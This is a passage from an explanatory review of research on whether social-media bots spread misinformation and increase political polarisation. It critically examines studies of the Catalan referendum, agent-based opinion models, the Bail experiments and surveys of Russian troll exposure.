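Other Covid-19 studies also suggest that bots played a modest role. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* calculated the average bot score each day for the accounts behind posts about vaccines. The median was 0.25 for posts with links to low-credibility sources and 0.22 for vaccine posts in general. The difference was statistically significant but very small. *Bots’ Activity on COVID-19 Pro and Anti-Vaccination Networks* looked at Spanish-language posts from December 2020 to April 2021 and found similar shares of bots among supporters of vaccination (14% of users) and opponents (16%).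 The bots that supported vaccination had the greater impact.

### Newer measurements

*Echoes of Automation* (2025) covers Brazilian politics on Twitter from August 2018 to June 2022. Bots mainly amplified a narrow range of emotional themes centred on Jair Bolsonaro, the president for most of that period, while humans discussed more candidates and issues. This finding does not show whether the bots' posts were true.

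*A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) has newer data, but from a rival platform that resembles Twitter. Only 0.08% of posts there linked to low-credibility sources, and on an average day, users shared links to reliable news sites 125 times as often. Ten accounts posted 62% of the low-credibility links. The analysis did not set out to measure bots, and the American study of supersharers suggests that accounts this active are not necessarily automated.

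## Whether bots increase political polarisation

Political polarisation can mean that groups move apart in opinion, or that they grow more hostile to each other, which researchers call affective polarisation. The usual argument that bots increase polarisation makes three claims: bots post divisive material, people see it, and it changes their opinions or feelings. There is fair evidence for the first claim, weaker evidence for the second and very little for the third.

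Writers often treat evidence of what bots post as evidence of how the posts affect readers. Tsvetkova and colleagues write that bots increase ideological polarisation, and cite the Catalan referendum, the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election as examples. But the researchers who studied the Catalan referendum examined what bots posted and whom they addressed, not whether any Catalans changed their minds. *Quantifying Bot Impact* (2025) lists immigration, climate change, vaccines and the war in Ukraine as issues on which earlier studies found bots "actively polarizing", a phrase that could describe either the posts or their effect on readers.

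### What bots posted about Catalonia

*Bots sustain and inflate striking opposition in online social systems* (Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico, 2018) is an early version of the Catalan study. It describes the mood of the discussion using software that scores the wording of posts in several languages, where 0 is neutral and scores below 0 are negative. For example, a post about injured demonstrators and a protest against the Guardia Civil, a Spanish police force, scored −0.43, and two posts about police violence scored −0.27 and −0.29.

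These scores measure how negative the words are, not how hostile they are towards the other side. For example, a factual report that police had injured a voter would score below zero, while an insult in cheerful words might score above zero.

Among humans, the average score was positive until 30 September 2017, the day before the vote. It then fell sharply, reached its lowest point around midday on 1 October, and later rose towards neutral. The scores of posts that bots directed at humans followed a similar course. Stella and colleagues also compared the two camps in the core of the network using a sign test, which checks whether clearly more than half of the scores fall on one side of zero. The posts that humans and bots directed at humans were mostly negative within the pro-independence camp and mostly positive among opponents of independence.

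The bots therefore matched the mood of each camp, but their operators may not have intended this. Most of what bots directed at humans was retweets, which repeat the original author's words, so a bot that retweeted supporters of independence at random would match their mood almost exactly. The sudden fall on the day of the vote can also be explained without bots, since people were sharing reports of police violence.

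The average sentiment of retweets of bots, by contrast, stayed close to neutral throughout. If bots had written many of the inflammatory posts that people retweeted, this average should have been well below zero. Positive and negative posts may have cancelled out, but the result does not support the idea that people were mainly spreading angry posts from bots.

Stella and colleagues then built a network of hashtags for each camp, linking two hashtags if at least one post contained both. The two networks had 4,132 hashtags in common. To see where the camps differed most, the researchers picked out hashtags that were central in one network and marginal in the other. Supporters of independence, unlike their opponents, combined hashtags about freedom and independence with others about fighting, dictatorship, police violence and shame on the Spanish government.

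In the text of the paper, the researchers write that the negative associations in the pro-independence camp came only from bots. In a figure caption, however, they limit this claim to the hashtags around #sonunesbesties, Catalan for "they are beasts", and write that both humans and bots contributed to the others. If the caption is right, humans made or helped make most of the hostile associations, and the finding that bots alone were responsible applies only to that hashtag and the ones around it.

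Even that finding depends on a classifier that sometimes mistook humans for bots. If only a few accounts combined #sonunesbesties with other hashtags, they could all have been angry people who posted a lot.

*Social Bots’ Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* cites an analysis of 7.7 million posts about the 2014 Indian election, in which bots expressed less polarised sentiment than humans and were less likely to change their stance. The paper adds that this does not make bots neutral, because some pick a side and post emotional material to attract attention.

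### Who sees the posts

The title of the published version of the Catalan study says that bots increase people's exposure to inflammatory content. But the researchers inferred exposure from retweets, mentions and replies, and did not observe what anyone saw. When a bot retweets someone, that person sees no new content, and people may never read the tweets in which bots mention them.

*Characterizing the role of bots’ in polarized stance on social media* (2022) examined people who had expressed a view on a controversial topic. It found that they rarely interacted with bots directly, and more often saw bots' posts by following them. Following bots is a more plausible route for influence than conversation, but people tend to follow accounts they already agree with, so a link between someone's opinion and the bots they follow does not show that the bots shaped the opinion.

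Partisans probably see more bot posts than other people do. For *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) ran automated accounts that had no political preference and each started by following a different news source. Those that started with partisan sources, especially conservative ones, ended up following more automated accounts. The researchers found no strong or consistent political bias in Twitter's news feed, so the difference came mainly from the accounts' early connections.

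Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found that exposure to the troll accounts of Russia's Internet Research Agency was even more uneven. They combined surveys of about 1,500 Americans with data on the posts in their Twitter feeds. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could have seen about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians.

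Because a few people saw most of the posts from these accounts, the accounts could have had only a limited effect on the average opinion of Twitter users. They could still have had a large effect on those few people, but most of them were already committed partisans. Their opinions therefore had less room to move further from the other side's, though the same may not be true of their hostility towards it.

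### Bots that make people fall silent

Two computer models describe how bots could affect a discussion even if nobody replies to them. Both are agent-based models, which simulate a population of agents, or artificial people who follow simple rules.

*Are social bots a real threat?* (Ross, Pilz and colleagues, 2019) builds on the spiral of silence, a theory in which people who believe they are in the minority tend to keep quiet. Their side then looks smaller than it is, which silences more of them.

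Every agent in the model holds one of two opinions and never changes it. Only the agent's confidence changes. At each step, the agent considers the contacts who are currently speaking and calculates

δ = (supporters − opponents) / (supporters + opponents)

The agent adds δ to a running total x, which cannot fall below 0. Confidence is then

c = 2 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) − 1

which lies between 0 and 1. Each agent also has a fixed threshold, called willingness to self-censor. It speaks when its confidence is above the threshold and stays silent otherwise. Silent contacts do not count towards anyone's δ.

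Suppose Anna has 11 contacts who are speaking, of whom 6 agree with her and 5 disagree. Her δ is 1/11, so her confidence grows. If two bots then join her opponents, she sees 6 supporters and 7 opponents, and her δ becomes −1/13, or about −0.08. If her running total was 0.5, her confidence was 0.24, and it falls to 0.21 after one step and 0.17 after two. With a threshold of 0.2, she stops posting after the second step, although she never replied to the bots and her opinion hasn't changed. Friends who agree with her now see one fewer supporter, and some of them may stop posting too.

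Ross and colleagues found that bots making up only 2% to 4% of the network could be enough to tip the balance of expressed opinion in two out of three cases. The result depended on the bots' position in the network and how densely its members were connected.

The "two out of three" figure sounds more dramatic than it is. The model tends towards apparent consensus even without bots, and when opinions are evenly divided, each side should win about half the time. If the figure means that the side with the bots won two times out of three, the bots changed the outcome in only about one case in six. The most central agent's opinion prevailed 60% to 70% of the time, so a small group of bots had about as much influence as one well-placed person.

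The even split is important because if one side starts with a clear majority, the minority is likely to fall silent anyway, and bots can change little. The agents also have to see the bots' posts and take them for the opinions of real people. On Twitter, bots made up more than 4% of active accounts by most estimates, but many of their followers were other bots. A bot with hardly any human followers would not affect Anna's calculation.

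Bots on opposite sides, such as those in the two Catalan camps, could also cancel each other out, because in this model only their net effect on what people see would matter. The model's network also has no separate communities, but real people often have mostly like-minded friends, who could keep them talking even if their side were losing elsewhere.

More importantly, the model ends in something close to the opposite of polarisation. Nobody's opinion changes, and the public discussion comes to look unanimous. Polarisation might follow if moderates fell silent sooner than people with extreme views, because each side would then hear only the other's most extreme members. But the model has no moderates, because each agent is either for or against.

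### Bots that persuade slowly

*The strength of weak bots* (Keijzer and Mäs, 2021) uses a model in which opinions change to explain how bots with little direct contact with humans could still spread their messages widely. Keijzer and Mäs argue that having so little contact may help the messages spread.

The model has 144 agents in a ring, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbours. Every agent holds three beliefs, and each belief comes in three versions, which the program assigns at random. For example, the versions of a belief about the origin of the coronavirus might be that the virus came from animals, from a CIA weapons programme or from a Canadian laboratory. A single bot is linked to some of the agents. Its beliefs never change, and one of them is a version that no agent held at the start, which makes the bot's influence easy to trace.

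At each step, the program picks a sender and one of the sender's contacts. The sender passes on a belief on which the two disagree, and the recipient adopts it with probability

p = (number of beliefs in common) / 3

People are more likely to influence each other if they already resemble each other, and they can't influence each other at all if they have nothing in common.

Here is an example, with X for the bot's unusual belief and numbers for the ordinary versions.

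| | First belief | Second belief | Third belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | X | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ben's friend Carla | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Ben has one belief in common with the bot, so he has a one-in-three chance of accepting its next message. Suppose he adopts X. He still agrees with Carla on the third belief, so he has a one-in-three chance of passing a belief on to her, and it may be X. But if the bot keeps sending messages until Ben has adopted all the bot's beliefs, he and Carla have nothing in common. He can no longer influence her unless somebody else first changes one of their beliefs. If the bot sends fewer messages, Ben and Carla have time to influence each other between messages.

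Keijzer and Mäs varied the share of agents linked to the bot and the share of all messages that the bot sent, each from 5% to 95%. They ran each of the 100 combinations 25 times, continuing each run until no belief could change. More links and more messages each made the bot less successful on average. According to their regression, the least connected and least active bot would convince about 94% of all agents, and the most connected and most active one about 56%.

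The effect of links alone was smaller. When the bot sent 15% of all messages, raising its links from 5% to 95% of the agents lowered its reach from about 84% to about 77% of the population (the sum of the figures for direct and indirect contacts). With few links, nearly all of the agents it reached had no direct contact with it.

Some of these "weak" bots were still quite active, since a bot that sends 5% of all messages in a population of 144 sends more than seven times as many as the average agent. But Keijzer and Mäs found the same pattern with bots that sent only one message in 144. The pattern also held when agents wrote to all their contacts at once, when the network was a grid or had more random links, and when links ran in only one direction, as follows on Twitter do.

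The one exception was a bot linked only to the twelfth of agents with the fewest contacts, which became slightly more successful when it was more active. It also did a little better than a bot linked to the twelfth with the most contacts. If that applied to Twitter, operators who have their bots mention famous users would be choosing the wrong targets.

The bot's high success rates depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The bot is the only participant whose opinion never changes, and it has no rival and unlimited time. A real campaign may last only a few weeks, and real people encounter other stubborn accounts and form opinions from sources outside Twitter. The model also assumes that people judge a message by how much they have in common with its sender. If people accepted messages from anyone, pulling Ben away from Carla would not reduce the bot's success.

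Like the silence model, this one gives little support to the idea that unanswered bots polarise people. A simulation can end with everyone sharing the same beliefs or with polarisation, defined as neighbouring groups that have no beliefs in common. Very active and well-connected bots tended to polarise the population. Weak bots succeeded in spreading their beliefs because they did not cause this split. If real bots are weak in this sense, the model predicts that they will spread their beliefs while polarising people less than strong bots would.

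Tsvetkova and colleagues introduce these two models with the sentence "This is how social media bots influence public opinion." Keijzer and Mäs are more careful and call the bots' effect a largely untested hypothesis.

Other models show how much the results depend on the design. *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics* (Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, 2022) simulates a bot with no direct links to other agents. The bot made up 1% of the population, yet it shifted the average opinion by influencing what a simple recommendation algorithm showed to everybody else. Tsvetkova and colleagues consider this mechanism important on Twitter, but the simulation shows only that it can work in principle. The shift in average opinion also doesn't show that polarisation increased, since everyone could have moved in the same direction.

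Lu and Lee (2024), in *Agents of Discord*, studied how bots could polarise people. They placed bots with different political positions in a bounded-confidence model, in which people are influenced only by opinions fairly close to their own. For example, suppose opinions run from 0 to 1 and people ignore anyone more than 0.3 away. A person at 0.36 and another at 0.64 can influence each other. If a bot on each side pulls the nearer person outwards by 0.05, the two end up 0.38 apart and can no longer do so. Bots can therefore polarise a simulated population if they pull from both sides, but only evidence from real people can show whether bots polarise them too.

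### Experiments and surveys with real users

In the best-known experiment, the researchers ran the bots themselves. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans about social policy, all of whom visited Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group money to follow a bot for a month. The bot retweeted politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices from the opposing side. At the end of the month, the researchers surveyed everyone again.

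Republicans who were offered a liberal bot to follow became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.11 standard deviations (one standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between a person's views and the average). Many people did not follow the bot or pay attention to it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. Bail and colleagues estimated it at 0.60 points, or 0.59 standard deviations, for people who complied fully. Democrats who were offered a conservative bot to follow became slightly more liberal, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment could only just detect an effect of 0.11 standard deviations among Republicans, so it could easily have missed an effect half that size among Democrats.

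This is good evidence that posts shared by an automated account can move one group's opinions further from the other's. But the bots shared posts by real politicians and journalists, and the participants had a financial reason to read them. The experiment also tested exposure to the opposing side, whereas the bots in Catalonia mostly addressed people within one camp and repeated what that camp was already saying, which could have a quite different effect.

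It is unclear whether opposing views usually drive people apart. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts Bail and colleagues' experiment with a two-month field experiment on Facebook, in which news from the other side reduced hostility between parties. The results could both be right, because the experiments used different platforms and material, and Bail and colleagues measured policy opinions rather than hostility.

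### Contact with Russian accounts

Two surveys covered people who had come across the Internet Research Agency's troll accounts during ordinary social media use, so they provide only indirect evidence about bots.

Bail, Guay and colleagues (2020) linked survey answers from 1,239 Democratic and Republican Twitter users in late 2017 to Twitter's data on the Russian accounts. They compared six measures of political attitudes and behaviour at the start and end of one month. They found no evidence that interacting with the accounts substantially changed any of these measures. The people most likely to interact with the accounts used Twitter often, were very interested in politics and had mostly like-minded contacts.

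Keijzer and Mäs point out that this analysis included only 12 users linked to the Russian accounts and took place a year after the election that those accounts had tried to disturb. How large an effect could it have missed? By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the groups. With 12 people in one group and 1,227 in the other, the limit is about 0.8. With 50 people in the smaller group, it would still be about 0.4. Surveying the same people twice lowers these limits somewhat, but the study could probably have missed an effect several times as large as the 0.11 that the bot experiment found among Republicans.

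Eady and colleagues studied the 2016 campaign and found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting. Their sample of about 1,500 is large enough to detect fairly small differences if exposure is evenly spread. With two groups of 750, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly 7 percentage points in vote choice. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, so only about 15 people in the sample had seen a large number of the posts. If those 15 are compared with everyone else, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 0.7 standard deviations.

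The two surveys suggest that brief or occasional contact with such accounts is unlikely to change people's politics much. They don't rule out a small effect on many people or a large effect on a few. They also couldn't measure indirect effects, such as journalists reporting on a Russian post or politicians repeating it.

### A larger estimate for Brexit and the 2016 election

In *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021) studied Twitter posts about the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American presidential election. They measured how human posting changed in the hours after bots posted. Most of the human reaction came within one or two hours. It was stronger when the bots' posts expressed the same views as the humans', so bots mainly prompted reactions from people who already held those views.

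The researchers then estimated how the votes would have turned out with less bot activity. They suggested bots could have added 1.76 percentage points to the vote for leaving the European Union and 3.23 points to Donald Trump's share. Leave won by less than four points, so moving 1.76 points from Leave to Remain would have almost erased its lead.

Both steps behind these figures are open to doubt. Bots and humans both react to news. If bots respond to a speech within seconds and people take half an hour, the human posts will follow the bot posts even though neither caused the other. Statistical controls for earlier activity reduce this problem but do not remove it. To estimate how posts affected votes, the researchers relied on the fact that places with more posts in favour of one side also gave that side more votes. But people who support a candidate both post about the candidate and vote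 for them, so this correlation could exist even if extra posts added no votes.

I expect the true effect on votes to be well below these estimates, though the survey by Eady and colleagues is too small to rule out a shift of two or three points. The survey also covered only Russian accounts, while the larger estimate covers bots of every kind. A change in vote share is not polarisation, however. The finding that bots lead people who already agree with them to post more often is more relevant, because people who hear mostly from their own side may grow more extreme. But an increase in posting does not show that their views changed in this way.

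### More recent field studies

*Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* studied climate activists' posts and found that the presence of bots made the activists' mood more negative but did not reduce their engagement. It treated the presence of bots as varying over time, which is an advantage over studies that add up a whole campaign. But a more negative mood is different from hostility towards opponents, and the bots may have been most active when the news was bad, which could also explain the change in mood.

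In January and February 2023, researchers used bots to try to increase Twitter users' interest in reliable news. *Incentivizing news consumption on social media platforms using large language models* describes how 28 bots replied to people who had posted about sport, entertainment or lifestyle. The bots used GPT-2, an early language model, to write replies that fitted each post, and added a link to a reputable news site. The experiment covered more than 28,000 users. Those who received the replies followed slightly more news accounts, but most of the effects were small and limited to people who already posted about politics.

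The researchers suggest that such bots could reduce polarisation, but they measured what people followed, liked and posted, not their opinions or hostility. Unlike most political bots of the 2010s, the bots in this experiment addressed people directly about something they had just written, yet had only a slight influence on their behaviour over two weeks.

There is stronger evidence that hostile posts can make people more hostile, whoever writes them. During the 2024 presidential campaign, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days. The extension moved posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democracy down for some volunteers and up for others. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports that the first group came to feel warmer towards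 the other party and the second group colder, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

That result makes it plausible that bots could add to hostility if they put more such posts in front of people. How much they add would depend on the share of hostile posts that people see because of bots. Suppose, using invented numbers, that bots account for 5% of the hostile posts in a typical feed, and that removing all hostile posts would lower hostility by 4 points. If the effect is proportional, removing only the bots' share would lower it by 0.2 points, which an experiment with 1,256 people would almost certainly fail to detect. A heavy user who follows many bots might see a much larger share. Researchers could measure that share, and test its effect on the users who see the most of these posts, with a browser extension that hides posts by suspected bots and posts that reached the user through a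 bot's retweet.
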